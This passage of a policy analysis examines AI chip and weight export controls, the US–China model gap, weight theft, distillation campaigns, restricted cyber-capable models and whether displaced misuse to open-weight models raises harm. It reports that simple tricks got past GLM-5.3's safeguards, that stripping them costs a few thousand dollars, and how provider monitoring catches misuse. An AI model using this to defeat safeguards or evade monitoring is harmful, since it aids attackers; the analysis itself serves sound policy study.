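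Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by more on dangerous skills than its overall ranking suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, tested whether the model could exploit 41 known software flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

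Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable models did so in six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one works. The simulation had no active defenders, who might notice the failed attempts, but the result shows that a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

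By December Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that within 93 days it reached a level previously associated with an American closed model. It still scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese developers probably narrowed the gap during 2026, at least on public tests, but had not caught up.

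### Why the lag is only months

A lag of several months seems short given the difference in compute. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead despite such differences.

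Effective compute is growing so quickly that a tenfold gap may mean a lag of only about a year. The measured lag is even shorter, so something else has probably helped Chinese developers.

Better researchers at Chinese companies are an unlikely explanation. Chinese developers have excellent researchers and have produced important new methods, but American companies can hire from all over the world. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho thinks companies with more compute are also more likely to find new methods, because they can run more experiments.

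Developers behind the frontier can save money by copying ideas that already work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. Chinese developers also learn from one another. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that their habit of publishing code and weights lets them stay close to the frontier despite having little compute.

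But American companies can read the same publications. Copying a new method also takes time, because even a company that understands it immediately may need about three months for a training run, while the leader makes further progress.

Spending figures offer a partial test of how much companies save by copying the leaders. If copying let them skip most of the experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than at the leading companies. Epoch AI found that the share was higher at MiniMax, though still less than half, but not at Zhipu. The comparison covers only three companies, so it is weak evidence either way.

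Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation, and guesses that it could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. At the growth rates assumed earlier, narrowing the gap to threefold would cut the lag from 14 months to between six and seven. That is close to the average lag Epoch AI measured, but different assumptions about efficiency would change the result.

A model's training compute is also an imperfect guide to its quality. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and, more speculatively, that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took over 100 times as many. Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher on Epoch's index, at a time when the best models' scores were rising by well over ten points a year. Ho suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. A company can therefore waste a large advantage in chips,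 which helps a careful competitor keep up.

The measured lag may also understate the real one. Tang Jie, the chief scientist and co-founder of Zhipu, said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have models they have not released, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese companies have released many of their best models. scaling01 adds that American developers test models more thoroughly for safety before release, which could hide about another month of their lead.

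None of this shows how large the lag would be without controls. A July 2025 article in AI Frontiers concluded that chip controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models, because those models scored almost as well as American ones. The article discussed what would have happened to China's chip industry without controls, but for models it only compared the two countries. Without controls, Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't measure the lag before them.

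A shortage of money could also explain part of the lag. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups, lacked compute because of both export controls and limited capital. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he may be right about DeepSeek even if many start-ups lack both money and chips.

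Ho thinks the compute gap has probably not changed much over time, which would explain why the lag has not either. He thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building far larger data centres. Kimi K3, released three months after he wrote this, reduced the measured lag, but one strong release is not enough to judge a forecast that covers several years.

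### Running many copies

A chip shortage affects deployment more directly than the quality of the best model. At the growth rates assumed earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute trains an equally good model 14 months later. If it has a tenth of the chips for running that model, it can run only a tenth as many copies, or serve about a tenth as many customers at the same speed. More efficient software lets it run more copies on the same chips, but the leader can use that software too.

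RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total compute was a more important American advantage than having the best model. It also predicted that China would match American models in 2025, but on Epoch AI's index it did not. The argument about total compute does not depend on that prediction, because automating a large amount of an economy's work requires running enormous numbers of copies of a model.

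Chinese companies seem to have struggled to serve their users. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek restricted access to its service for software developers after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. That year, Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting supply or raising costs.

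The shortage has also limited what Chinese companies can offer abroad. In mid-2025 the only known plan to use Huawei's AI chips outside China was for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

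The evidence from revenue is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A chip shortage would help explain this, but so would lower prices or weaker demand. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Running fewer copies of a model could eventually lead to worse models as well. Developers increasingly use AI for their own research, and a company that can run more copies of a better model may improve its next model faster. In April 2026, Ho thought this effect was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. Chinese models could then fall further behind even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same.

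People outside China can avoid China's chip shortage by downloading a model's weights and running the model on their own chips. According to Luong, by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

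## Controls on model weights

Anyone who downloads a trained model skips training, the most expensive step. A government or company that wants to keep a dangerous ability scarce therefore has to control model weights as well as chips. Weights are harder to control because running a model doesn't use them up, and a person who gives away a copy still has the original.

Weights are also quick to copy. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3. The model has 320 billion weights, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 43 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The recipient needs at least five H100s to run the model.

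In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones on people's own computers.

Because a single leak can supply everyone, the risk grows with every organisation that holds a copy. If n organisations hold copies and each has an independent chance p of losing one in a given year, then:

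chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 2% each, the chance is 18% with ten holders and 64% with fifty.

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until someone leaks the weights, another developer publishes a comparable model, or a competitor reproduces the abilities from the model's answers. Even perfect security of the weights would prevent only the leak.

### Guarding the files

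*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., RAND, 2024), the standard work on weight theft, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to bribed employees. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
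| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

They recommended keeping weights on fewer machines and giving fewer people access, and thought no company could yet reach the fifth level.

Companies have since adopted some of these ideas. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security measures, including a second person's approval for sensitive access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, the speed limit would give security staff much longer to notice a theft. At one megabit per second, stealing a model the size of GLM-5.3 would take about 30 days, and stealing one with 2.8 trillion weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, would take about 260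 days. But Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, not at a state that made the company a priority target.

Thefts by states are hard to count because copying a file leaves the original in place and the thief has no reason to announce it. The best-known leaks came through people who had permission to access the weights. LLaMA leaked this way, and in January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked a version of its model. Customers who use a model over a network never receive the weights, so they can't leak them, and the developer can later cut off their access.

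### Holding a model back

Developers can limit who uses a model as well as who holds its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. Vetted security companies tested the model during that time, and then anyone could download it.

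Two weeks is enough to fix a few serious flaws, but not to update software worldwide. Z.ai also probably could have done little if the tests had gone badly after publication.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It opened the model to paying users about 11 days before publishing the weights. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes how the company also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. This is more promising than adding refusals, which leave the skill intact. A determined group could still train the skill back in, but it would need data and expertise as well as the weights.

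Refusals give little protection once the weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of compute. Many attackers would not even need to spend that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government, which also has an interest in the question, reached a similar view of the model's capability.

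Existing rules mostly assume that a developer stays in control of its model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds that this leaves significant gaps in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The American government's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open models altogether, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

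### Licensing the export of weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have been the first American licensing system for weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories were largely exempt. The government abandoned enforcement two days before companies had to comply, so nobody can measure what the rule would have done.

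The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This was sensible, since a licence can't keep a capability from people who can already download a better model. But it let foreign developers narrow the rule by publishing stronger open-weight models. If officials had judged power by general benchmark scores, many closed models would have become exempt within months.

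China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. It covers putting a restricted model on servers overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

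A Chinese licence could do more than an American one to slow the spread of strong open models, because Chinese companies publish most of them. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. The draft treats open-source releases leniently, which suggests that Beijing wants to keep that option without using it yet. A licence would apply only to future models, so people could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

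### How far behind open models are

Withholding a model's weights keeps its capabilities exclusive only until open-weight models match them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones as of December 3. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

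Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag twice as long in October. Other estimates fall between the two or close to them:

| Source | Date | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open model | December 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
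| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

The furniture test appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The July figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, which had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) averaged the lag since January.

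The choice of model explains part of the difference between three months and six or seven. Lee and Barry's best open model was GLM-5.3, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Including Kimi might not have changed their result much, since Moonshot had reduced its ability at the skill they were measuring.

The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by one day every day between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks when Lee and Barry published, so its lag at release was closer to five months. Measured at release, the best open model was about two months behind in general ability and five in cybersecurity.

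Open models do not always trail by more in cybersecurity than overall. In July 2026 CAISI judged that Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, so its lag was shorter in cybersecurity. Which lag is longer probably depends on what the developer chose to train for and which tests the evaluators picked.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the cyber scores also rest on only a few tests. Raschka leaves out closed models that companies have not yet released to the public.

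Raschka's earlier figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. A planner would do better to expect a lag of two to seven months than to extrapolate from the latest model.

### Learning from a competitor's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities from a model without having its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. The House committees say federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent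 accounts to collect answers from American models.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the copier gained. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model comes closer to measuring that. The company trained a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family in two ways. One version learned by trial and error on practice problems, and the other from about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help.

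| Test | Trial and error | Taught with R1's answers | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| Programming | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| Science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The last column shows the fraction of the gap between the trial-and-error version and R1 that teaching closed. These results are impressive because the student was much smaller than its teacher. But DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning. American companies generally hide most of their models' reasoning, so an outsider would probably learn less from the same number of answers.

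Older evidence is less favourable to distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. Distillation seems to work best when the student model is already capable and the copier collects answers in the specific area it wants to copy.

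Events in 2026 offered a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies tightened their defences in late summer, and Chinese companies then released no major flagship for about two months. Some observers took this as proof that Chinese progress had come from copying. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) answers that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved anyway, and reports Moonshot's statement that new designs, not distillation, explain Kimi K3's strength.

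Neither side's evidence is strong. Two quiet months can easily occur by chance in an industry with a handful of leading companies. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot could have used answers it collected before the tighter defences were in place. The release does show that those defences did not immediately stop Chinese progress. A longer lag in 2027 would be better evidence that they worked.

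### What the Mythos restriction gained

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start, so it offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Participants used it to search their own and other critical software, and found more than 10,000 flaws.

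An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. But Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was small. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 162.

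The tightest restriction lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An attacker then had to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights to reach the underlying ability. That same month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were catching up so fast that restricting Mythos hardly mattered.

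GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after Mythos Preview. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived".

GLM-5.3 ranked slightly lower on other tests. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, five points below Mythos Preview. The top score among closed models rose from 157 in March to 171 in September, so five points is about two months of progress at that pace. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

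By December, open models had roughly matched the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, but it was unclear whether they had matched its full range of hacking skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro was stronger overall, but its developer had weakened it in this area. Weights with this ability stayed scarce for four to eight months, depending on how closely an open model must match Mythos Preview, and the upper figure will rise if no open model closes the remaining gap soon.

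Keeping the weights secret probably caused most of that delay. If Anthropic had published them in April, every attacker could have had them the same day. If it had sold access in April with the safeguards it used in June, the extra risk would have been much smaller, because simple tricks did not get past those safeguards. Limiting access also left fewer accounts from which a competitor could distil the model.

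A head start is only worth what defenders do with it. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainer repairs it and users install the repair:

share of exposure removed = share of flaws repaired × share of users who install the repairs

If maintainers repaired half of the 10,000 flaws by August and 60% of users had updated, the programme would have removed 30% of the exposure. Both percentages are illustrative, but the benefit of finding many flaws can shrink quickly when some go unrepaired and some users don't update.

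Repairs can even help attackers until users receive them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to build working attacks on six releases, which cost roughly $1,000 each and required only one click from the victim. Future programmes like Glasswing will therefore gain more if maintainers also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

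Defenders also benefit from open models. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some that were about 40 years old. A small charity or a hospital in a poor country was not included in Glasswing but can download GLM-5.3, if it has someone who can use it.

It is too early to say how much damage the new models have done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a run of critical flaws disclosed within weeks. Lambert's best guess is that defenders are working harder to find and fix problems, which would produce many disclosures even without many attacks. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find the most alarming of these flaws, in the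 programming language PHP.

Some attackers have already used models less capable than Mythos. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

Many American companies with lawful purposes now choose Chinese weights too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into this. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash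 had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought that replacing one could take six months.

Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Spending figures are therefore almost useless for measuring how widely companies use these models. A company can also rename a downloaded model and build it into a product, so customers may be using it without knowing.

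The evidence mostly suggests that American restrictions did not drive these companies to Chinese models. American companies can buy access to nearly all the leading American models, and Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese ones for tasks such as customer service, which don't require hacking ability. Companies must also have begun adopting Chinese models before the Mythos restriction could have had any effect, because the committees opened their investigation in April 2026 in response to a pattern they already saw emerging.

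The committees attribute the trend to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Interconnects likewise says that some users will always pay for the most intelligent model, but that switching to an open model saves a lot of money once it can do a particular job. Open models can do more jobs each year, and SemiAnalysis found in August 2026 that they had become good enough for paid coding work.

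Price alone does not explain the choice. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens (pieces of text) for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that only wanted cheap answers could stay with OpenAI. A company with the weights can retrain the model on its own data, keep customers' messages on its own servers and use the same version for as long as it likes.

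American developers could publish their best weights too, but most keep them secret. This secrecy helped Chinese companies win customers. Safety is only part of the reason for it, since companies that sell access to a model would lose income if anyone could run it. Even if every security restriction disappeared, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not publish their leading models.

The committees want the United States to build competitive open models, and they would bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. They compare the problem with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one way, because software can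 be changed without replacing physical equipment, and DoorDash estimated that replacing a deeply embedded model would take months.

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on December 1. It is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that should hardly matter for summarising support calls. If companies switch to it from Qwen and Kimi, the main obstacle to using an American model was the lack of a good one they could download. If they don't switch, price, quality or the trouble of switching matters more to them than where a model comes from.

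## When displacement makes harm worse

A control can shrink an activity and still increase the harm it does, if whatever survives becomes more dangerous. Suppose a share q of the activity survives, and each surviving unit does k times as much harm as before. Then:

harm after the control ÷ harm before it = q × k

Harm falls only when q × k is below 1. If 70% of the activity survives (q = 0.7) and each unit does 50% more harm (k = 1.5), then q × k is 1.05, so harm rises by 5% even though the activity shrinks by 30%.

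A weak control backfires more easily than a strong one. The break-even value of k is 1 ÷ q, which is 3.3 if 30% of the activity survives and 1.1 if 90% does. When people respond in different ways, each group has its own q and k, and the overall effect is the sum of q × k across groups.

The value of k probably rose in some of the earlier cases and fell in others. The Czech limits on cold medicine may have raised it by handing the methamphetamine trade to more organised groups. Homemade explosives often fail, which would lower it. None of those cases provides a measurement of k, but a change to an American painkiller nearly does.

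### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin pills release the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed them got the whole dose at once, which made the drug popular for misuse and more likely to kill. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was hard to crush. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole got the same pain relief as before.

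The whole country received the new pill at the same time, so economists had no states without it for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Any effect of the new pill on drug use should have been largest where misuse had been highest.

Misuse fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014, and by nearly half in the states where it had been most common. Heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in states with high and low misuse before 2010, but from 2011 they rose faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in misuse due to the new pill was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, when the national rate was only about 1 per 100,000.

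That figure comes from dividing 2.5 extra deaths by a 0.8-point fall in misuse, but the size of that fall is uncertain. Compared with earlier survey years, misuse fell by only 0.4 points, which would double the figure. The direction of the effect is more certain. It stayed the same when the economists left out Florida, where the authorities were closing clinics that sold opioids freely, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern.

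Alpert and colleagues also estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The death rate doubled in those years, and they calculate that without the new pill it would have risen by 21%. They extrapolated to a hypothetical US state where nobody had misused OxyContin, so 80% is best read as an upper estimate.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested each month for a change in the trend of heroin deaths. The best fit was September 2010, one month after the reformulation. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a drop in its trend that quarter, so a general crackdown is a less likely cause.

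Neither team found a net reduction in deaths. Alpert and colleagues detected no change in total overdose deaths, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that heroin deaths had replaced, one for one, the opioid deaths the new pill prevented. In terms of the test, q × k was probably close to 1.

In a footnote, Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at 0.15% for people who misuse pain pills and 0.5% for people who use heroin, which gives an estimate of 3.3 for k. With that ratio, if 30% of OxyContin misusers had switched to heroin, harm would not have fallen even if everyone else had given up drugs. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, in which about 23% said they had switched to heroin. At that rate, the people who switched would have caused about 77% of the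 original harm, so total harm would have fallen only if everyone else caused less than the remaining 23%.

This is a rough guide, because people in treatment are not typical and those who switched may not have faced the average heroin user's risk. From 2013, authorities saw more deaths involving fentanyl, which dealers were mixing into heroin, so people who had switched in 2010 came to depend on a much deadlier supply.

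### Did users go straight to heroin?

Later researchers argue that these studies overlooked other pills. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used newly released records of every oxycodone shipment in the United States from 2006 to 2014. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or closer to 20% after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest were generic versions that people could still crush.

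Zhang and Guth calculate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost sales in cities where OxyContin misuse had been high. When they included generics, they found that the new pill had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. They got the earlier result when they left generics out. Heroin deaths rose most in places that had used a lot of generic oxycodone.

On this account q was high and k was close to 1, because most users changed brands. But Zhang and Guth did not observe individual users either. They estimated misuse by combining local sales with state surveys. People who buy more of one kind of pill in a city tend to buy more of the other, so the two are hard to separate.

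Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, found displacement in two steps. By January 2012, increased sales of Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid, had offset 41% of the fall in OxyContin. In February, Opana's maker introduced a version that was harder to crush, and states where Opana had been popular then had a further wave of heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that heroin deaths would have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016 if Opana had not been available as a stepping stone.

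Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, tested which date best explained West Virginia's shift from prescription to illicit opioid deaths. The third quarter of 2011, when total shipments of the main prescription opioids peaked, fitted better than the OxyContin change a year earlier. A better fit in one state doesn't establish the cause. Even if they are right, users still turned to more dangerous drugs when pills became scarcer, but in response to a shortage of prescription opioids in general rather than the change to OxyContin alone.

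An expert panel that considered the evidence in 2020 could not separate the new pill's effect from the effects of police action against clinics and the influx of heroin and fentanyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020).

The studies disagree about how many people switched to heroin because of the new pill, and when, but no national study found that the pill reduced total deaths. Some people certainly moved to a deadlier drug, so k exceeded 1 for them. The average k for everyone who had misused OxyContin remains uncertain.

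### Monitored and unmonitored models

Like the new pill, a closed AI model with safeguards seems hardly different to most customers but gives someone bent on misuse a reason to look elsewhere. Heroin, however, was deadlier than the drug it replaced, while open-weight models are generally a few months behind closed ones in capability. If displaced AI use is more dangerous, it is mainly because nobody can watch it or stop it.

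A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request, record it, close the account and warn the likely victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, revealing how the operation tried to avoid exposure.

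Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an espionage operation that the company linked to a known Russian group. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and says it shared what it learned with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have had records of the group's activity.

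The damage one user can do has also grown. In October 2025, OpenAI saw attackers using AI to speed up old methods, but not gaining new offensive abilities. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

Monitoring has limits too. Criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations through Claude. OpenAI increasingly finds attackers using several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. The companies' reports describe only the misuse they caught, so they are a poor guide to how much went undetected.

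### Estimating k for AI

A rough value of k for someone who moves from a monitored model to an open one depends on how good the open model is and how often the provider would have stopped the user:

k = open model's success rate relative to the closed model ÷ share of attempts the provider fails to stop

Kimi K3's results in the British and American network-attack simulation suggest a starting point of about 15% for the first number. Nobody has a reliable figure for the second. The table shows k for several possibilities.

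| Open model's relative success | Provider stops 50% | Provider stops 80% | Provider stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 20 |

k can be high simply because the monitored service allowed little harm to begin with. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks on a closed model, and 65% would succeed without safeguards. If the provider stops 95 of them, about three of the remaining five succeed. If a new rule then drives all 100 attempts to an open model with a 10% success rate, ten succeed, and harm roughly triples.

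Adding the safeguards in the first place, by contrast, reduces harm even if all 95 blocked attackers move to the open model. About three attacks then succeed on the closed model and nine or ten on the open one, compared with 65 without safeguards, so harm falls by about 80%. The benefit shrinks as open models improve, and disappears if they become as good as closed ones and every blocked attacker switches.

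Safeguards on closed models are worth having even when some users can avoid them. A rule that shuts large groups of customers out of monitored services, such as a ban on everyone in a particular country, is riskier because the provider can no longer monitor the few dangerous customers among them. The effect depends on whether those customers would otherwise have used a monitored service and whether they have a good open model to turn to.

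Copying models can also make harm worse. Anthropic argues that models illicitly distilled from its own are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that the danger grows if their developers publish the weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing this, but the argument is plausible because a developer that wants a model's abilities doesn't need to reproduce its refusals.

### Hidden supply is often worse

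Smugglers charge for their risk, and their customers cannot complain to the manufacturer. A hidden supply therefore tends to be more expensive, smaller and less reliable than an open one. The higher price lowers q, because some people buy less or give up. Poor quality can lower k, because those who continue achieve less.

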